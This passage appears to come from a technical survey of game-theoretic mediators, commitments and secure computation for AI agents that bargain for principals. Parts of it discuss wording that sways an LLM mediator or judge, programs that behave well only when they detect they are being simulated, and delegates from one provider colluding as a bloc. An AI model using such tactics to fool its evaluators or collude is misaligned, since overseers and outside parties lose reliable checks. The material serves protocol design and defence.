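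Designers of coordination protocols also have to check the guardrails on different delegates together. Suppose two delegates each choose stag or hare. Hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, while stag is worth 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. If honest reports normally lead to hare, then hare is each principal's best choice against an honest counterpart, and a guardrail that changes stag to hare appears harmless. But it also removes the equilibrium where both choose stag, so the highest total welfare in equilibrium drops from 8 to 6.

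### Choosing which delegate to send

A principal can be honest with its delegate and gain an advantage by choosing a different one. Madmon and Tennenholtz model this choice as an agent-design game. Each principal picks a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and the delegates then interact. A principal's payoff is what its delegate obtains minus what the delegate costs. A mediator that only helps the delegates once they meet does not influence the earlier choice of delegates.

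In the bargaining example mentioned earlier, more expensive models increase the total that the two sides have to divide. The tool that looks up market prices also increases it, but gives principal 2 a larger share. These are the payoffs after costs, with principal 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Principal 1: expensive | Principal 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 2: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
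| Principal 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Principal 2: expensive, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Principal 2: cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Principal 1 does better with the cheap model whatever principal 2 does, and principal 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. In the only equilibrium, each gets 3.90, so total welfare is 7.80. If both used expensive models without the tool, welfare would be 8.14 and both would be better off, though principal 1 would gain only 0.01. That outcome is not an equilibrium because principal 1 could gain 0.93 by switching to the cheap model, and principal 2 could gain 0.81 by switching to the cheap model and using the tool.

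A designer should be suspicious when a new delegate changes how the gains are divided much more than it increases their total. For example, if both principals use cheap models, adding the tool raises principal 2's payoff by only 0.05 and lowers principal 1's by 0.72. To detect such cases, the designer can estimate the payoffs for every pair of delegates and compare the pair the principals choose with the best available pair.

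In a case study, Madmon and Tennenholtz examined 13 language models using data from GLEE, a benchmark of models in economic games. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to bargain for them through alternating offers, and Alice's model goes first. The payoffs are averages over many settings, which differ in how costly delay is, what each side knows, and how long bargaining can last. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

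The two interventions described earlier started from this equilibrium. When the choice was restricted to Gemini models, Alice chose Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bob chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, and welfare rose by about 11%. When the mediator recommended pairs of models, with a linear program setting both the vouchers and the probability of each pair, welfare rose by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

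The method matters more than these particular recommendations, because a platform would have to update the payoff table whenever a new model came out.

In the bargaining example, a mediator would have to pay the principals 0.93 + 0.81 = 1.74 to make two expensive models without the tool the dominant choice, but welfare would rise by only 0.34. A delegating mediator can reach the same outcome without payments. It deploys the two expensive models if both principals join, and if only one joins, it makes the equilibrium choice for that principal. This works only if the mediator controls deployment, because otherwise a principal could join and then quietly replace its delegate.

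One objection to mediating this choice is that markets correct themselves as participants learn and adapt, and that intervention could discourage experimentation. Madmon and Tennenholtz agree that some settings need no mediator. They call for mediators that can explain their decisions and for ways to identify the settings that need one, for example by looking for unequal information or computing power. Their own example supports a stronger answer, which is that learning can reinforce an inefficient outcome. Each principal's choice is best whatever the other does, so the more the principals learn from experience, the more reliably they will end up at 7.80. The payoffs in that example are invented, but the equilibrium in the case study was also inefficient.

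Another objection is that a mediator can be unfair. It can take away one principal's advantage or hurt firms outside the game, such as the seller of a tool that the platform bans. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring that nobody lose, penalising plans that impose large losses, or including the affected firms in the model as players. A rule that neither principal may lose would forbid the tool ban in the bargaining game, but the random plan described earlier makes both principals better off and achieves nearly the same welfare as the ban.

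### Wording that sways the mediator

In the standard theory, a player reports its type by choosing from a fixed list. A mediator built on a language model may instead read a page of text, and two accounts of the same facts can lead it to different conclusions. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) define persuasion robustness in *SoK*, a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents. An agent has this property if it always makes the same report when a counterpart's messages convey the same facts.

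They work out the harm that a lack of this property can do in a second-price auction. If wording can move each bidding agent's bid by up to δ, the item may go to a bidder who values it less, with a welfare loss of up to 2δ. With δ at 5, an agent whose principal values the item at 100 might bid 95 and lose to an agent that bids 97 for a principal who values it at 92. A seller that could push every bid up by 5 would collect 5 more without changing who wins.

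To detect the problem, an operator can restate the same facts in several neutral ways and check whether the mediator records the same type each time. Asking several models to read each report may help less than expected, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues asked models to judge 120 answers, 72 of which human raters had judged below the standard for approval. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72. Requiring Gemma 4 E4B to agree reduced this to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable verdict on the other two.

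If the errors of any two readers have correlation ρ, n readers protect against random error only as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine readers protect as well as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2. The test with Qwen and Gemma measured ordinary mistakes, not persuasion, but a text that sways one model could well sway a similar one. Requiring readers to post deposits that they lose if caught approving bad work can deter bribery but does not prevent shared errors.

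A more promising reply is to keep the interpretation of text separate from the rule that settles the outcome. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, develops this idea for paid advice and calls it settlement factorization. Suppose a company asks several agents how to migrate a computer system, follows one plan, and later pays each agent according to how good its advice was. If a single model reads the advice, chooses the plan, judges the result and sets the payments, an agent's wording can influence its own grade. The proposal divides the work into four parts:

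1. Turn each report into a standard record of its claims, forecasts and evidence.
2. Make the decision using all the records.
3. Judge each adviser on evidence that its own report cannot influence, such as hidden tests or a later audit, and pay it by a fixed rule.
4. Write the explanation from the settled decision and its documented sources.

Some influence may still leak through. Let ε be the most that an adviser's own report can change the probability of any set of judgements about it, and let L be the most that its payment can vary with the judgement. Let γ be the amount by which honesty would beat lying if the separation were perfect, and D the most the adviser could gain from swaying the decision itself. Honesty is still optimal if

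γ > D + 2Lε.

Suppose γ is 1, L is 10 and ε is 0.03. Leakage can then reduce the advantage of honesty by 0.6, so honesty is safe as long as D is below 0.4. Doubling all payments doubles γ and L and raises that limit to 0.8. But if ε is 0.06, the possible loss is 1.2, which exceeds γ, and raising all payments doesn't help because the loss and γ grow in proportion. Higher pay can therefore outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but not the adviser's ability to sway the judge. The company could settle a random half of the cases by an independent reference, which would bring the effective leakage back to 0.03.

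A mediator cannot adopt this scheme unchanged, because a player's report is supposed to affect the outcome and no later test will show how much a principal valued its favourite format. But the mediator can use one component to read the text and record a type, and a separate, fixed rule to pick the format and charge the fee. Suppose a principal with a weak preference words its text so that the first component records a strong one. If the fee is 2, the principal gains 1 from getting its format more often but pays 2, so an accurate record would have left it better off. If honesty is optimal under the rule, a principal does not benefit from a false record, whether it came from a lie or from clever phrasing.

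That protection disappears if the wording can also get the fee waived, so the reader should have no say over fees. It also fails if one principal's text can change how the reader records the other. When both principals are strong, each expects 6. If principal 1's text makes the reader record principal 2 as weak, principal 1 gets 7 and principal 2 gets 5. The mediator should therefore read each principal's text without showing the reader the other's. Sun and colleagues give a similar condition for bidding agents, which should fix their private values before they see any message and then receive only verified facts in a standard form. It is hard to build a filter that removes the persuasion without removing facts that matter.

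### Groups that deviate together

The obedience condition does not protect a plan against groups of agents that deviate together. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* calls a plan k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can increase their payoffs by deviating. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out that coalition members will probably communicate, so a plan should remain resilient when they do. It also defends limiting k on the grounds that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. That argument is weaker for software agents, which can exchange messages very easily.

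Often no outcome can resist every possible coalition. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation*, show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is the only outcome that no single player wants to leave, but the two players together would leave it for mutual cooperation. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar instead propose finding the plan that minimises the largest average gain available to any coalition. With the payoffs used earlier, one such plan has both players cooperate half the time and both defect the other half. Either player could still gain 0.5 on average by always defecting, and each would gain the same if both agreed to always cooperate. Such a plan always exists, but players would not follow it as a recommendation, and it is hard to compute when many players affect one another. A designer may also want to allow some joint deviations,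 such as this pair's move to mutual cooperation, which makes both players better off.

Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, pursue a weaker goal, the semi-strong equilibrium, in which any joint deviation that benefits every member of a group leaves at least one member wanting to deviate again. In their example, three pirates divide 300 coins, and each gets 100 unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two get 150 each. A designer adds the option to betray. If one pirate defects and another betrays while the third cooperates, the betrayer takes all 300. If two betray, they kill each other and the third takes everything. Cooperation is then a semi-strong equilibrium, because two pirates who agree to defect will each be tempted to betray the other, which makes their agreement unstable.

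The general construction lets players bet on what others will do. Suppose a player is supposed to pick L half the time. A bet on L pays 0.5 if it is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, so its average payoff is zero while everyone follows the plan. If a coalition needs that player to pick L every time, the other members can earn 0.5 by betting on it. The player incurs a large penalty whenever someone predicts its choice correctly, so it will want to choose L less often. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that bets of this kind can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong if payoffs are bounded. If types are also independent, the bets make that equilibrium at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium of the enlarged game. No player needs to bet in the intended equilibrium, so the designer would not expect to pay anything.

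They leave open how much the designer would have to promise, and suggest that it could bluff because it never expects to pay. Bluffing would be risky for a mediator whose influence depends on keeping its commitments. The method also relies on coalition members being free to betray one another, so it gives little protection against agents that can bind themselves to a coalition, perhaps through a second mediator, or against several delegates that secretly serve one principal.

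A single player can also undermine a protocol by promising payments to the others. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, when player 1 yields and player 2 goes straight. Suppose player 1 binds itself to pay 20 to player 2 whenever that happens. Yielding while player 2 goes straight would then give player 1 −19, which is worse than crashing, so player 1 will always go straight. Player 2 then has to yield, which raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers welfare to 2. Player 1 never has to make the payment, so the warning sign for a designer is the promise itself, particularly a promise of a large payment tied to the outcome that the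 protocol recommends.

Geffner and colleagues propose that players make such pledges publicly, in small, capped steps, and continue only while everybody agrees. No single pledge is then large enough to upset the equilibrium that the players fall back on if someone misbehaves. Except in some degenerate cases, the players can reach any division of the maximum welfare that they all strictly prefer to the original equilibrium. A mediator could run the process and enforce the pledges, but it would need some way to prevent players from making binding promises elsewhere.

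Delegates may also act as a group without any agreement between their principals, because they run on the same model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that each advise many clients and try to maximise their clients' total payoff. New equilibria can appear only when a provider advises players in more than one role, such as both buyers and sellers. Otherwise, the outcomes are the same as in the original game.

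In one example, two players get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −5 and the defector gets 0. One provider advises 90% of the players in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's −0.4. Both averages are better than the −4 from mutual defection, but any client of the large provider could gain by ignoring the advice or changing provider. In other games, such as one where the majority choice wins, the larger provider's clients do better.

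Shaki and colleagues assume that clients always obey and that providers optimise for their clients as a group, whereas today's language models mostly aim to help each user separately. Even so, a designer should know how many delegates come from each provider. If one provider supplies four delegates, the protocol should withstand those four acting together. If delegates from one provider all changed their behaviour at once without exchanging messages, that would be a sign that they are acting as a bloc.

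### Collusion against outsiders

A protocol can resist every coalition of its players and still harm people outside the game. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two sellers, who cooperate by charging a high price and defect by charging a low one. A delegating mediator that makes both charge the high price raises each seller's payoff from 1 to 2. If the high price costs buyers 3 in total, sellers and buyers together are worse off by 1. The plan still meets the participation condition, and delegating is an equilibrium.

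The obedience, truthfulness and participation conditions leave out the buyers' payoffs because each condition compares a player's payoff with what that player could get by acting differently. Buyers have no move in the sellers' game, send no report, and cannot refuse to join, so none of the conditions applies to them. Self-enforcement means only that the sellers will keep to the plan. The operator can run a cartel even if it is honest, publishes its rule and follows it exactly.

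A better mediator may do more harm when sellers use it to fix prices, because cartels often fail when members cheat. Delegation removes the opportunity to cheat, and a plan that resists coalitions also prevents groups of sellers from breaking away to charge less.

A designer or regulator can look for this kind of collusion by asking where the players' gains come from. In the format game, both principals gain because their agents stop clashing, and nobody else loses. In the sellers' game, the gains come from the buyers. Comparing prices with and without the mediator would reveal the difference, which is most urgent to check when all the players are on the same side of a market.

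Madmon and Tennenholtz's suggestion of modelling affected outsiders as players is a good start, but counting the buyers' losses in total welfare helps only if the mediator wants to maximise that total, and a mediator that works for the sellers may not. A stronger safeguard would be a participation condition for outsiders, requiring the plan to leave them at least as well off as they would be without the mediator. This would rule out the high price. The sellers have no reason to accept this condition, so a regulator or the platform would have to impose it.

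A regulator could also raise the penalties for collusion until the sellers are in an enforcement game, in which no mediator can help them. Or it could use Geffner and Tennenholtz's idea against the cartel by rewarding any member that reports the others. Such rewards are less likely to work if the sellers all rely on the same provider. Shaki and colleagues describe advertising platforms that bid for many advertisers, several of which may want the same space. If such a platform kept its clients from bidding against one another, the website selling the space would earn less, even though no advertiser had made an agreement with a rival. The advertisers would have nothing to report, so the regulator would have to examine the platform's bidding.

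## Replacing the mediator with commitments or cryptography

Every protocol so far depends on a mediator that follows its announced rule and keeps the players' secrets. Two rival companies may not know of a mediator they both trust. They can often get the same outcome without one by making commitments that depend on each other's commitments, paying one another to comply, or jointly computing the recommendations a mediator would have made. The commitments have to be readable, the payments need a reliable check on who complied, and the joint computation needs either enough well-behaved participants or cryptography.

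### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the delegating mediator cooperates for a player only if the other player has also delegated. If agents can read each other's code, a player can write a similar condition into its own agent. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. An equilibrium of such a game is called a program equilibrium. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players that both submit this program get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player that deviated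 gets at most 1.

This solution is brittle because it requires the programs' text to match exactly. Two programs that behave identically but name a variable differently would defect against each other. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to behaviour instead. With a small probability ε it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally. Every program further up the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain averages 20 steps. Against this program, one that always defects gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

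The method fails if a program can detect whether it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game. The method also doesn't solve equilibrium selection, so safe Pareto improvements would still be useful.

### Disclosure on conditions

Reading code is not enough when the players have private information, because a program may need to know the other player's type to choose a good action. If players can prove their types, they will often do so voluntarily. A player with a strong position has reason to prove it, which makes a player that stays silent look weak. Economists call this unraveling. It can fail when the proof also exposes something the other side can exploit.

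DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries that are close to war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Suppose country 2 is equally likely to be weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance, and only country 2 knows which. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, so a weak country 2 accepts any offer of at least 0.2, while a strong one needs 0.6. Country 1 averages 0.5 if it offers 0.2 and fights when country 2 is strong. It would get only 0.4 by offering 0.6, so it offers 0.2, and half the time there is a war.

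Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the location of a weak point in its defences. Country 1 could then attack that point, gaining 0.1 and costing country 2 a further 0.3. (Without inspectors, country 1 would have to guess between two locations, and we assume that a wrong guess costs it too much to be worth trying.) For a strong country 2, the possibilities are:

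| | Country 1 | Country 2 (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, followed by war | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unconditional disclosure | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A strong country 2 prefers war to unconditional disclosure, so it keeps the inspectors out, and refusing inspection is therefore not proof of weakness. In the third row, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.65 to a strong opponent and 0.25 to a weak one. Either type of country 2 then gains 0.05, and country 1's average rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

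Commitments without proof would not be enough, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in an earlier version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that conditions would be unnecessary if country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. AI agents may often be unable to do the equivalent, because an agent that proves something about itself by sharing its code or its network's parameters may also reveal exploitable information.

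### What conditional disclosure can achieve

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games in which players can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional on one another's commitments. It identifies the equilibrium payoffs as exactly those that meet two conditions:

- **Feasibility:** some plan produces the payoffs. The plan may depend on everyone's types and may use a random signal that all players see.
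- **Interim individual rationality:** for each player j, the other players have a joint punishment policy τ₋ⱼ such that, whatever j's type tⱼ is, the plan gives j an expected payoff of at least max E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ], where the maximum is over j's actions aⱼ.

The second condition is a participation condition for a player that already knows its type and expects the others to punish it for refusing. The theorem has no truthfulness condition because disclosures in this model have to be true, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit on bargaining does not apply. In the earlier buyer-seller example, the mediator had to block one beneficial trade in twelve to keep reports honest. If both traders could prove their values on condition that the price would be halfway between those values, they could complete every beneficial trade.

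The theorem assumes a common prior, a trustworthy random signal, the ability to prove one's exact type, and commitments that can respond to other commitments. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, each player commits to the following:

1. Disclose its type to every player that has made the prescribed commitment, and to nobody else.
2. If all the players have made that commitment, carry out the plan.
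3. If one has not, join the others in punishing it.

The punishers share their types with one another to coordinate, but not with the player that deviated, which might use the information to avoid the punishment. In earlier proposals, players disclosed their types unconditionally, which left the punishers open to exploitation and made fewer outcomes possible.

Conditional disclosure can help even when no secret weakness is at stake. In an example from the 2022 paper, two firms bid for a good, the higher bidder wins, and both pay their bids. Each firm's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only that firm knows it. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and a firm with value s bids s²/2 and expects a profit of s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value could bid a token amount and the other could bid nothing. A firm with value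 s would then win with probability s and expect a profit of almost s², about twice as much.

As with Tennenholtz's program, the commitments in the proof recognise only exact copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a version on Oesterheld's idea. Their program simulates the others to check whether they disclose and carry out the plan, and with probability ε it discloses and carries out the plan itself without checking the others' final choices. With several players, each simulation starts several more, so the number of simulations could grow without limit. To prevent this, the programs at each level share a random draw that determines whether they all stop. No program learns which level it is on, so none can tell whether it is in a simulation. If u is the highest payoff in the game, no player can gain more than u × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by submitting a different program.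 When ε is 1%, this limit is about 2% of u.

Agents built by different developers would have trouble meeting these requirements. An agent has to convince others that the code it shows them governs its behaviour, but showing that code may reveal the agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. A neural network's commitments may also be implicit in its parameters, where an independently trained agent might not recognise them. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their model needs, and they present the model as an ideal standard for agents without a trusted third party.

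### Paying each other to comply

Players that cannot read each other's code may still be able to pay each other. Earlier, a mediator changed the players' incentives by promising its own money. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study promises that the players make to one another, using this Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
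| Row cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose Row plans to defect and wants Column to cooperate. Column would gain 0.2 by defecting too, so a payment of 0.2 for cooperating is enough to stop it. Row would pay up to 0.8, because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.2 if Column defected. Any payment between 0.2 and 0.8 suits both players. If Row pays 0.2, it ends up with 0.8 and Column with 0.2. Their total rises from 0.4 under mutual defection to 1, but Row gets all of the gain.

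The players can do better still by paying each other to cooperate. When both are cooperating, each would gain 0.4 by defecting and lose 0.6 if the other defected. Each can therefore promise to pay the other 0.4 for cooperating. The payments cancel out, and each player keeps 0.6. If both promise slightly more than 0.4, cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the other does.

Liu and colleagues call such an arrangement a self-enforcing transfer equilibrium. It consists of a plan and a set of promised payments, each of which the recipient receives only if it keeps to its part of the plan. The arrangement must meet two conditions:

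- **Stability:** no player could gain more by departing from the plan than the payments it would forfeit.
- **Compatibility:** what a player promises to any group of others is no more than it would lose, in the worst case, if that group departed from the plan.

When each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player interactions, as in every two-player game, suitable payments can support any plan with the highest possible welfare. Each player can use its own payoffs alone to calculate the most it would pay. Liu and colleagues also describe a learning method in which each player repeatedly pays its partners according to how much better they treated it than they could have. A partner then earns more when the payer does better, so a selfish partner learns to increase their combined payoff. In simulations with 64 players, these payments raised welfare.

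The payments need an escrow that holds the money and releases it only after checking what each player did. The escrow must be reliable, but its job is smaller than computing a plan from everybody's secrets. Checking is harder if the plan tells players to randomise, because one observed action can't show whether a player used the right probabilities. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing a plan without randomisation, since at least one such plan always achieves the highest welfare.

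### When a player pays and also deviates

The two conditions leave a gap, because they consider a player's payments and its actions separately. Liu and colleagues show this with a variation on the game:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.55 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Mutual cooperation gives the highest welfare, but Row would like to pay Column to cooperate and then defect itself, which would raise its payoff before payments from 0.6 to 1. To prevent this, Column has to promise Row at least 0.4. Row will promise Column no more than 0.2 in return, because Row gets at least 0.4 by cooperating even if Column defects. This leaves Column with at most 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4.

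This arrangement passes both tests. If Column only withdraws its payment, Row may defect and leave Column with 0. If Column only defects, it gives up what Row would have paid it and gains nothing. But if Column does both, it gets at least 0.5 whatever Row does. No set of payments avoids this problem, so the players cannot sustain mutual cooperation with payments alone. Liu and colleagues prove only that their equilibrium holds in a version of the game where a different agent makes each of a player's decisions, so that no agent can change both the payment and the action.

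To close the gap, they bring back a mediator and give it legal backing. The mediator offers each player an action to take and a fixed payment to make or receive. The player must accept both or decline both, so it cannot pay others to comply and then deviate itself. The payments add up to zero, and a player accepts if it would get at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. In the example, each player can guarantee itself 0.5 and would get 0.6 from mutual cooperation, so both accept and no payment is needed.

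With binding offers, suitable payments can support the outcome with the highest welfare in any finite game. But this is now a form of delegation and requires someone who can enforce a contract. It also assumes that a player that declines expects the worst from the others. Liu and colleagues call this a non-credible threat, because the others may not want to carry it out. The mediator has less to do than many of those described earlier, since it doesn't need to correlate the players' actions or send secret recommendations.

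### Computing the recommendation together

Players that want only advice can sometimes produce it themselves by exchanging messages. In the format game, each principal could pick 0 or 1 at random, and they could use L if the numbers match and S if they differ. As long as one principal picks at random, the other can't change the odds. Neither principal must see the other's number before committing to its own, so each first sends its number in a cryptographically locked form and unlocks it once both have arrived. A principal that sees it has lost might refuse to unlock its number, so a refusal should lead to the other principal's favourite format.

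That works because both principals are allowed to know the result of the toss. But in the best plan for Chicken, each player must learn only its own recommendation. Secure multi-party computation makes this possible. Each agent i has a private input xᵢ, and the agents run a procedure that gives agent i the value fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) and reveals nothing more about the other inputs. If the inputs are reported types and the outputs are recommendations, this procedure can replace a recommending mediator.

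A common technique splits each secret into random shares. Suppose two principals want to add their values, 9 and 5, without revealing them, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101, as hours do at 12. The first principal splits 9 into 60 and 50, which add up to 110 and wrap to 9. The second splits 5 into 30 and 76. One server receives 60 and 30 and adds them to get 90, while another receives 50 and 76 and gets 126, which wraps to 25. The two results add up to 115, which wraps to 14, the correct total. A single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so neither server learns anything about the principals' values. Multiplying or comparing secrets takes more work because the servers have to exchange messages.

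### How many players can misbehave

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern combined the cryptographer's usual question, whether a procedure survives participants who try to sabotage it, with the game theorist's question, whether participants gain by departing from it. Their standard, (k, t)-robustness, extends the k-resilience described earlier. It also requires that up to t further players with unknown goals can neither harm the rest nor help a coalition of up to k self-interested players to profit. They asked when players can reproduce a mediator's outcome by "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, all the positive results use techniques from secure multi-party computation.

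Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved matching limits in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*. The last two columns of the table give the smallest group that meets each threshold.

| Number of players | What the simulation needs besides private channels | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | Nothing | 4 | 7 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment | 3 | 6 |
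| More than 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | 3 | 5 |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | 2 | 5 |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and a trusted registry of public keys | 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the players can reproduce the mediator's equilibrium exactly. In the other rows, a player may gain an amount ε by deviating, which the designer can make as small as desired. A punishment is a way of playing that leaves the deviators worse off than under the plan, whatever they do. The cryptographic results also assume that players have limited computing power. Below each threshold, those tools cannot simulate at least one mediated plan, but they may still be able to simulate others.

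Many of the limits come from the difficulty of identifying a liar. Suppose player 1 tells player 3 that the coin came up L, while player 2 reports hearing S from player 1. Player 3 can't tell which of them is lying. More honest players would help. Digital signatures would also help, because player 2 would have to produce a message that player 1 had signed. A registry of public keys reduces the number of players needed because it lets players verify these signatures.

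The registry also has to be trustworthy, and Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that their results partly shift trust from the mediator to it. They argue that a group on the internet may still find it easier to rely on a registry than to hire a mediator it trusts, especially when alliances change constantly.

If two of four delegates come from one provider and might act together, k is 2, and private channels alone would be enough only if there were at least seven players.

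The thresholds in the table apply when messages arrive on a known schedule. Without one, a player that has gone silent looks the same as one with a slow connection. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) shows that some mediated plans are then impossible to simulate with 4(k + t) or fewer players, so four players are no longer always enough when k = 1 and t = 0.

### Why two players are the hard case

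When there are only two players, neither has a third party to confirm its account or help it finish the computation if the other stops. Without cryptography, two players cannot even approximate some mediated plans, including when they can punish each other. Cryptography makes this possible, but a player that obtains its result first may still gain by refusing to send the last message.

Suppose two players each hold half of a secret. Each gets 1 if both learn the secret, 2 if it alone learns it, and −0.5 if the exchange breaks down. If they know which round will reveal the secret, both will withhold their messages in that round. The protocol can prevent this by mixing real rounds with dummy rounds that nobody can tell apart in advance. If a round is real with probability α, withholding a message yields an expected 2α − 0.5(1 − α), which is no better than the 1 from cooperating as long as α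 is at most 60%. At 60%, the exchange takes fewer than two rounds on average. If learning the secret alone were worth 20 instead of 2, α could be at most about 7%, and the exchange would take about 14 rounds on average.

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prove that this dependence on the payoffs is unavoidable in general. For two players, no limit on the expected running time works for every set of payoffs, even with cryptography and a punishment. Without a punishment, the expected running time must also grow as ε shrinks, and in their construction halving ε roughly doubles it. Two earlier proposals, one for two players and one for three, used a bounded number of rounds and so cannot work in general.

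Two principals could instead hand the computation to outside servers, which have no stake in the result. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) tested such a system with 2 to 17 agents negotiating over which items to include in a deal. One server proposed changes, and two others held shares of the agents' values and checked whether each change raised the total. The system revealed only the final deal. With 17 agents, one version took 10,659 seconds (about three hours) and exchanged 2.3 terabytes of data. An older method took 677 seconds and exchanged 71 gigabytes, but it revealed every proposed deal along the way, which gave clues about the agents' preferences.

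All the servers ran on a single laptop, so these times exclude network delays. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take about five hours by itself. Most of the computing time with 16 agents was spent generating secret random numbers, so better methods for that step could make the system much faster. The privacy guarantee assumes that the servers follow the procedure and that the two holding shares do not collude, because together they could reconstruct every agent's values.

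Secure computation also does not make the agents' reports true. A human mediator might notice an implausible number, but the servers never have access to it. The principals therefore still need a rule that meets the truthfulness and obedience conditions.

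## Checking the mediator and the agents' compliance

A principal that joins a mediated protocol depends on four things it cannot see for itself. The mediator has to follow the rule it announced, and it has to keep the reports secret. The other players' reports have to be true, and their agents have to do what they agreed to do. In the format game with private preferences, each of these can fail separately:

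| Requirement | How it could fail | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator follows its rule | It favours principal 2 more often than it announced | Secure hardware that certifies which program ran |
| The mediator keeps reports secret | It tells principal 2 what principal 1 reported | The same hardware, with limits on what the program may output |
| Reports are true | A principal with a weak preference claims a strong one | Fees that make honesty pay, or audits |
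| Agents comply | Principal 1 uses L after the mediator recommends S | Self-enforcement, or software that blocks a breach |

A self-enforcing plan should work without anyone watching the agents, but only if the designer had the payoffs right. Suppose the company that supplies principal 1's model secretly pays it 6 whenever it uses L. When the coin in the original format game comes up S, obeying is still worth 3 to principal 1, but using L is now worth −2 + 6 = 4. Principal 1 will therefore always use L, and principal 2, which keeps following the coin, will average 0.5 instead of 4.

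In that game, obeying the coin beats disobeying by at least 5, so a hidden payment of less than 5 would have done no harm. A designer who is unsure of the payoffs should record what the agents do, even when this is unnecessary in theory. If an agent ignores advice that it should gain from following, the designer probably has the payoffs wrong.

### Why a player cannot see the mediator cheat

A player that sees only its own recommendations has little evidence of whether the mediator is following the announced rule. Suppose a corrupt mediator uses the best plan for Chicken, which half the time tells both players to yield and otherwise tells only one of them to. The mediator passes player 2's recommendations to player 1, and player 1 goes straight whenever player 2 is told to yield. As shown earlier, this leak lowers player 2's payoff by an average of 2 per game.

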